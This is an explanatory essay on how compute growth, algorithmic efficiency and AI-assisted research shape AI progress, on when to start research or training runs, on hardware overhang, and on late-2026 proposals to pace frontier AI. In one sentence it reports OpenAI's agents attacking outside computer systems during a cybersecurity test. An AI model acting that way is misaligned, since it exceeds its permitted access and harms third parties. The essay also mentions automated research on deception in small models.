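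A model trained with at most 10²⁶ FLOP uses at most a fifth of the computation used for Grok 4 in 2025, and at most five times the estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year for the three years after GPT-4, or 216-fold in total, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 1,080 times GPT-4's effective compute. Algorithms would account for 77 percent of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, they would still account for two-thirds.

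The disclosure covers most but not all Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning as well as initial training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The pattern may also be weaker at other companies. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, although it cannot see their data. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

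Yet Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending helps explain how both statements can be true. An H100 running at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation does about 6 × 10²² FLOP over a five-year life. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore uses the lifetime output of about 1,600 H100s, which cost roughly $50 million with electricity at 2023 prices. Buildings and network equipment might double that. Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute, so the whole run would cost about as much as it spends in one day.

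Much of the remaining computation serves customers, but some of it goes into experiments. To find out whether a new algorithm works, researchers have to train models with it, usually many times, with different settings and model sizes. The final training run can therefore be small even though finding the method took a lot of computation. If so, counting only the FLOP used to train finished models understates how much progress depends on hardware.

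Companies with less compute offer a rough test of how much progress depends on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that a shortage of compute makes experiments harder. Chinese models have still stayed fairly close to the leaders. This is only weak evidence that experiments need little compute, because followers can copy published methods or train on the outputs of stronger models. The leading companies would have nobody ahead of them to copy if their own compute growth slowed.

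### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made this dependence explicit in a model with two equations. The first relates effective compute to the time horizon, again at a 50 percent success rate:

time horizon = F(A × C),

where C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is a function that the model does not specify in advance. The second describes how researchers improve algorithms:

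rate of increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. As A rises, each further percentage improvement takes more experiments, so efficiency can keep growing at a constant rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. In the long run,

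growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E.

Under this equation, experiments on a fixed number of unchanged chips would still produce better algorithms, but at a steadily falling rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that after a change in compute growth, algorithmic progress moves halfway to its new long-run rate within months at recent growth rates, and somewhat more slowly once compute growth has fallen.

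From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and the compute used for research and training grew exponentially at roughly constant rates. In the model, this implies that F is a power law, so that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If experiments and training runs also keep their shares of the total, then

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research and training compute.

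Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Time horizons doubled about every seven months over those years. If that pace went with fivefold yearly growth in compute, the model gives the following results for slower growth:

| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon | Years until tasks are ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7 months | 1.9 |
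| 2.5× | 12 months | 3.4 |
| 1.56× | 25 months | 7.0 |
| 1.41× | 33 months | 9.0 |

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms, so comparing them shows how the time horizon changes with compute alone. After adjusting for each family's and benchmark's starting level, a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families, explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, leaving the large ones with relatively little data. After a correction based on the Chinchilla formula, the line explained 95 percent.

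The fit spans about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the evidence is limited. The researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks, and they say they measured Llama's less carefully than usual. The test also concerns only the first equation. It supports a power law between compute and time horizon when algorithms stay the same, but it cannot show whether better algorithms depend on more experiments.

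Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace projected for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would reach a time horizon of one month at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continued.

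The delay is longer for harder milestones because models are further from them when growth slows and have to cover more of the distance at the slower pace. A one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability, for example, arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued. A slowdown that began two years later would delay every milestone by less, since models would be closer to each one when growth slowed.

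These dates depend on the assumption that research labour does not limit algorithmic progress. In the second equation, the rate of improvement depends only on experiments and the existing level of algorithms, so a company that doubled its research staff without adding compute would not improve its algorithms any faster. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly to simplify the mathematics. They acknowledge that it rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems do the research and improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware.

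### What sped up research at Anthropic?

A year later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got access to internal Anthropic data that bear on this assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the performance of released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and also interviewed about 15 employees.

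The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. It thought other factors had been more important in late 2025.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Lorica reports a range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and only 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, though data on internal models make that reading harder to defend. METR used Anthropic's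 version of an index that applies the method of Ho and colleagues, so the acceleration also depends on how well one number represents capability. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence the team had found most informative.

If the estimate is roughly right, it is a problem for the simplest form of the slowdown model, in which progress can double in speed only if the growth rate of compute doubles. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so either research labour matters after all, or Anthropic had greatly increased the compute it used for experiments.

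Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that both happened. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes each researcher K times as productive, researchers can produce K times as many ideas and programs to test. Extra computing for experiments then becomes more valuable, which gives the company a reason to increase it K-fold too. If it does, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55 percent of the effect coming from labour and 45 percent from compute. METR credits 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80 percent in the same proportions attributes 44 percent of the whole acceleration to AI itself and 36 percent to research compute. The remaining 20 percent comes from other factors.

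The distinction matters if hardware growth slows. If AI assistance prompted the increase in research compute, it is reasonable to call AI the cause of both effects, but a company that could not get more chips would have only the effect of the assistance. Suppose the two effects together doubled the speed of progress, and Tadepalli's shares are correct. His formula then gives a speed-up of about 1.6-fold for the same AI assistance without the extra increase in research compute.

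Statements from Anthropic's staff give the argument some support. Tadepalli quotes one researcher saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. Another said that only ideas and compute now limit the work, and code no longer does. The assessment found no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following year, but Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding more. The statement that training compute did not cause the acceleration does not rule out research compute as a cause.

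Tadepalli's calculation still relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than a published record of its research compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You documents rapid growth in total spending since 2023, but growth at a constant rate would not explain a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. Research compute would have to have grown faster than before. Tadepalli also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, but Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from paying customers. By his estimate, though, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute to bring AI's share back to 80 percent.

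In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, draws a narrower conclusion from the assessment. He thinks it counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, that more research labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. But a doubling is too small to test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speed-up at several times the present pace. The public evidence seems to support no more than this, especially since Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

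The slowdown forecast therefore needs to include labour as an input. Whitfill and colleagues add it in an appendix, using a formula much like Greenblatt's. If labour growth and compute growth fall together, the original result does not change. They consider this plausible for human researchers because the same investment pays for both. The number of AI systems doing research could keep growing for longer. However, these systems run on chips, so their number cannot grow independently of hardware unless each one takes less computation to run.

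The two formulas give an estimate of how much this could help. Suppose compute and research labour have been growing at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 80 percent as fast, and labour has Tadepalli's weight of 0.55. If compute growth halves while labour keeps its pace, growth in the time horizon falls by 38 percent instead of 50. To prevent any slowdown, labour would have to grow about 2.6 times as fast as before, which ordinary hiring growth could not achieve, though AI assistance might for a while.

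### Progress on fixed hardware

The extreme case is a world in which AI systems do all the research and hardware hardly grows. Forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion if progress then keeps accelerating. The loop is that better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find the next improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the outcome depends on a quantity called r, which researchers often estimate as

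r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

If r is 1, doubling research input doubles efficiency. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough AI research labour to make the next round faster. If r is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh the added labour and progress slows.

Methods that help more at larger scale can make r look too high. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a new design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at the training scale common when researchers discover it. After developers increase training compute a thousandfold, the same design improves efficiency fourfold. Someone who measures it then will credit research with the full fourfold gain, though most of it came from larger training runs and researchers with fixed hardware would have gained only 1.1-fold.

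Davidson nevertheless thinks the error is small in practice, because AI companies probably compare their algorithms every few months. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that a new method's advantage grows with compute as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. The comparison would then overstate the method's advantage by a factor of about 1.1 after three months, 1.7 after a year and 13 after five years. Gundlach and colleagues measured large effects by comparing designs across a decade, so their results are weak evidence of the error in a company's quarterly comparisons.

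He also describes how a company could remove the bias. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

- To match the 2026 model with 2025 algorithms, the company would need 10²⁶ FLOP. The usual calculation therefore gives an efficiency gain of 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3-fold.
- For the corrected figure, the company trains a model with 2026 algorithms but only 10²⁵ FLOP. If 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

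Because r depends on growth rates, which are logarithms, a fall from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, enough to turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson's correction could therefore change the outcome if r were close to 1, but would matter little if r were well above it.

The compute needed for experiments may be a larger obstacle than scale-dependent methods. The usual estimate of r divides by the growth of all research inputs, including compute, but on fixed hardware only labour can grow. With Tadepalli's weights, doubling labour alone raises total research input by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so progress would accelerate only if r were above about 1.8 instead of 1. Better algorithms would ease this constraint somewhat by reducing the compute that some experiments need. But the largest experiments would still have to share the same chips, and researchers could not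 discover methods that only work at scales they never reach.

Davidson himself considers compute bottlenecks "still very plausible" and says the evidence could go either way. He still expects full automation of AI research to make progress on fixed hardware much faster than it is now, even if that progress did not keep accelerating. This would be a large exception to the forecast of Whitfill and colleagues, in which slower compute growth always means slower progress.

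Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their newest algorithms perform at the previous year's scale. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also argues for releasing the data that would settle such questions. Companies have a commercial reason to refuse. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

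## What hardware growth implies for when to do research

When hardware improves quickly, a researcher who starts next year will have better machines than one who starts today, which is a reason to delay some projects. The oldest analysis of when to start is about a single long calculation, but similar reasoning applies to AI training runs, safety research and proposals to slow AI down.

### When waiting finishes a calculation sooner

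*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) considers a scientist with a fixed budget who buys one computer and runs one long calculation on it. The paper is partly a joke about going to the beach instead of working, but its result is sound.

Suppose that the speed a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's computer and the scientist waits s months before buying one, the calculation finishes after

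s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Each month of waiting adds one month to the first term. It also shortens the running time, at first by N × ln 2 ÷ 18 months. Waiting therefore pays if this saving is more than one month, which means that

N > 18 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computers finishes earliest if the scientist starts at once. A longer one finishes earliest if the scientist waits until a new computer could do the whole job in 26 months. That wait is 26 × ln(N ÷ 26) months, where N is the number of months the calculation would take today. Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a calculation that would take 41.2 months today. By this formula, the scientist would wait about 12 months and finish about 38 months from now, roughly 3 months sooner than by starting at once.

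| Months of waiting | Months of running | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| 6 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| 12 | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| 24 | 16.4 | 40.4 |
| 36 | 10.3 | 46.3 |

Waiting a year is best and saves just over three months. The saving grows quickly for larger jobs. A 100-month calculation finishes in 61 months if the scientist spends the first 35 waiting.

Waiting for better hardware finishes a computation sooner only if the computation would take longer on today's hardware than the doubling time of price-performance divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. If price-performance doubles every two years, this threshold is about 35 months. Slower hardware progress raises the threshold, so people have less reason to wait.

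Few research projects consist of one calculation that long. The formula also assumes that the scientist learns nothing from starting early and cannot move the work to a newer machine halfway through. Most AI research consists of many shorter experiments, each influencing the next, and the result gives no reason to delay them.

### The longest sensible training run

Training a large AI model is closer to the case that Gottbrath and colleagues had in mind. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, fixed the deadline instead of the amount of work. They asked when a developer should buy its chips to get the most computation by that date. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T gets computation in proportion to

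e^(gS) × (T − S).

If a run must end by a fixed date, starting later gives it better chips but less time to use them. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of price-performance. If price-performance doubles every 18 months, this is 26 months.

Better algorithms and larger budgets also reward waiting, so their growth rates add to g.

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest sensible run |
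|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The argument holds even though developers don't usually work to a fixed deadline, because many companies start runs at different times. Among the runs that finish in a given quarter, the one closest to the best length will have used the most computation, so a later starter will have overtaken a company that started much earlier.

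The calculation is less reliable for budgets. A developer that can add new chips during a run doesn't need to wait for more money, because money that arrives later can still go into the same run. But it may be unable to change the algorithms it chose at the start. With these assumptions, Sevilla and colleagues get a limit of 10.2 months. Their model doesn't cover developers that rent a small part of the available chips. These developers could wait until shortly before the deadline and then use a very large number of chips at once.

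Epoch AI later repeated the calculation, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, and got a limit of 8.6 months on the length of a training run (interval 6.1 to 14.2). The training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). If training compute is growing fivefold a year and runs stop getting longer, that growth would fall to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster.

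The limit also depends on how fast the field is moving. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would be just under six months. If budgets levelled off and algorithms slowed in proportion, with chips improving 1.41-fold a year and algorithms 1.5-fold, it would rise to about 16 months. Longer runs could then offset a little of the lost growth in compute.

### Early and late safety research

Safety researchers who wait get better information as well as better computers. In 2014 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed when people should work on existential risks, threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He pointed out that we see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that another risk mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have solved the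 problem anyway, or that later tools make it easy.

Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early:

- **Setting direction.** If a field is heading the wrong way, an early correction saves more wasted effort.
- **Improving skills and organisations.** People who train early can use their skills for longer.
- **Growth.** Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting others early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
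- **Work in sequence.** Some research has many stages that must follow one another, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before the next. Ord was least certain about this reason, because the business examples he knew involved only a couple of years.

When Ord was writing, experts in a survey gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and leading AI researchers gave 2050. Because that was so far off, Ord thought that specific technical research might be less than a tenth as valuable then as it would be later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable. He made an exception for early technical research that would show whether a risk was real or persuade other academics to take it seriously.

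He later added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some technical work early. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each extra researcher-year will matter more. Suppose a field does 100 researcher-years of work this year, doubling every two years. It will have done about 720 researcher-years after four years and about 62,000 after sixteen. If the value of an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total, it is about 85 times as high in the four-year case. Preparing for early danger can therefore be worth more even if later danger is much more likely.

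A peak in the yearly chance of transformative AI makes this argument stronger. In the earlier illustration with 12 equally likely orders of magnitude and no better algorithms, the chance over eight years was 40 percent with rising budgets, compared with 10 percent with flat budgets. Safety research that takes eight years to produce results would therefore come too late in four cases out of ten with rising budgets, instead of one in ten with flat budgets.

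Ord's own reasoning also supports technical work much more strongly in 2026 than it did in 2014. Researchers can now study systems that resemble the ones they worry about, and several forecasters put AGI or the full automation of coding around 2030. Even a two-year sequence of experiments would take up much of the time left before then.

These forecasts may still be wrong. If budgets level off first and progress slows sharply, people who spent the late 2020s training new researchers will have chosen well. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning for deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world. He thinks this matters even more for how a community divides its work than for any one person's choice. Some people can prepare for an early date and others for a late one.

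### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do research are an extreme case of the later tools Ord mentioned. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

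If AI agents that can do research become cheap and reliable, some human research will turn out to have been started too early, because people could have finished it sooner by waiting for the agents. A project that takes 50 people three years uses 1,800 researcher-months. In principle, 1,800 agents as productive as those people could finish it in a month. But if the project includes ten month-long experiments, each depending on the one before, it will take at least ten months no matter how many agents work on it.

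People should therefore put more of their present effort into work that agents will need or cannot speed up. The agents in the August study worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Somebody has to find new failures, devise ways to measure them and check whether the agents' solutions work. Long experiments and new laws also take time that agents cannot shorten.

Leaving all the remaining safety research to future agents would be risky, because the same agents can make AI more capable. The amount of safety research they do will also depend on how much of their computing power companies set aside for it. The period when agents are good enough to help but not yet dangerous could be short. Extra time during that period would be worth more than extra time before it, which is one of the main arguments for slowing down now.

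### Hardware overhang and the case against a pause

One objection to a pause in AI training is that computing power would keep accumulating. If the stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, about six times (2.5²) as much computing power would be available after a two-year pause. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated slightly faster growth in AI computing capacity, 2.6-fold over a year. When the pause ended, developers could use the accumulated chips, known as a hardware overhang, to train a much larger model at once, skipping the intermediate models in which researchers might have discovered new problems.

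The size of the jump depends on what else continues during the pause. The table assumes that the largest training run uses the same share of the world's chips as before the pause. It compares each jump with the recent 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute (fivefold from training compute times sixfold from algorithms).

| During the two years | Effective compute available afterwards | Equivalent time at the recent pace |
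|---|---|---|
| Chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, algorithms don't improve | 6.25× | 6.5 months |
| Chip purchases stay constant, algorithms don't improve | 2.2× | 3 months |
| Chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, algorithms improve sixfold a year | 225× | 19 months |

In the first case, developers would quickly regain about six months of progress but would still be about a year and a half behind. In the third case, they would be only five months behind. Better algorithms would contribute much more to the jump than extra chips, so a pause that stopped large training runs but allowed research on algorithms would cause little lasting delay.

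One reply to the objection, reflected in the second row, is that a pause would also reduce investment in chips. Companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to earn more. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of it is less than a year old. If companies bought only as many chips in each of the next two years as they had in the past year, the stock would grow to 2.2 times its original size. However, companies commit to data centres well in advance and also need chips to serve existing customers, so a short pause would probably reduce chip growth less than a long one.

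Another reply is that developers could absorb the gains gradually. If they doubled the size of their largest runs every three months after the pause, with safety tests at each step, they would take about eight months to use a sixfold increase. Each company would benefit from moving faster than the others, so gradual growth would require a rule or agreement that stayed in force after the pause.

A sudden jump in the size of training runs is also possible without a pause, since Colossus 2 could already complete a run more than 50 times the size of the largest one known. The overhang is therefore a good reason to keep limits on training after a pause ends, but it does little to justify rejecting any pause at all.

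### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI down without stopping it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a cybersecurity test. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

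Amodei's argument about timing resembles Ord's. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show many of the relevant problems, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

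*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposed a law that included a limit on how fast AI systems could improve their successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model for such work. Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

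Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models remain once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

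Another question is who should set the pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the first essay. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. So far, the industry largely does regulate itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms of a White House meeting with AI leaders on 29 September: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

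Training compute by itself is a poor basis for limiting AI development, since Anthropic has advanced the state of the art with relatively small runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using loss instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This limit would account for better algorithms as well as more chips, and it would still apply however much hardware accumulated.

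OpenAI's data show that such a limit could start to matter quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the loss falls as much in five months as it previously did in three years.

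As Kaplan notes, loss measures only the initial training, not reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would hardly have slowed the progress between them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but warn that companies could get around it. For example, a developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its measured loss would understate its abilities.

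Another proposal would restrict how companies use their chips. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66 to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. It would publish this breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors would check it. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing figures on how companies allocate compute.

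Such a rule needs a definition of capabilities research that companies cannot easily evade. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They still want to exempt enough safety research to give companies a use for the chips freed from capabilities research.

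Hardware growth would gradually undo a limit on capabilities research that is set as a share of a company's compute. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 percent reduces the compute for that research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the research will be back to its original amount of compute after about 16 months. If it grows fourfold a year, close to the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending, this takes about 10 months. To prevent this, regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the absolute amount of compute.

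Some researchers want a much longer delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments postpone AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades, until they have adequate protections. Over decades, cheaper hardware would matter more than any stock of unused chips. If price-performance doubled every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 after twenty years. Governments would then have to monitor far more potential developers, or restrict the production and sale of chips.
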